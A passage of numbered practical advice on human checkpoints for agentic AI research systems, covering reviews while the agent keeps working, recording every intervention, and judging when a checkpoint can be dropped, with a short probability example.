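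5. Let the system keep working during less urgent reviews. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide, recommends that researchers read the agent's report from time to time and adjust its plan while it continues. It warns that an agent with too little detail in its plan may spend a long time on an unproductive idea, so this works best after someone has approved the design.
6. Record every intervention and what it changed. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes a system for materials research, sorts interventions into seven kinds, including corrections to a method, changes of goal and decisions to stop. It keeps them in the same record as the agents' own decisions, so a reader can trace a conclusion back to both.
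7. After a number of runs, move or drop the checkpoints that never change anything. Five quiet runs are too few to judge by. Even if one run in five contains an error that the reviewer would catch, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five in a row will contain none.
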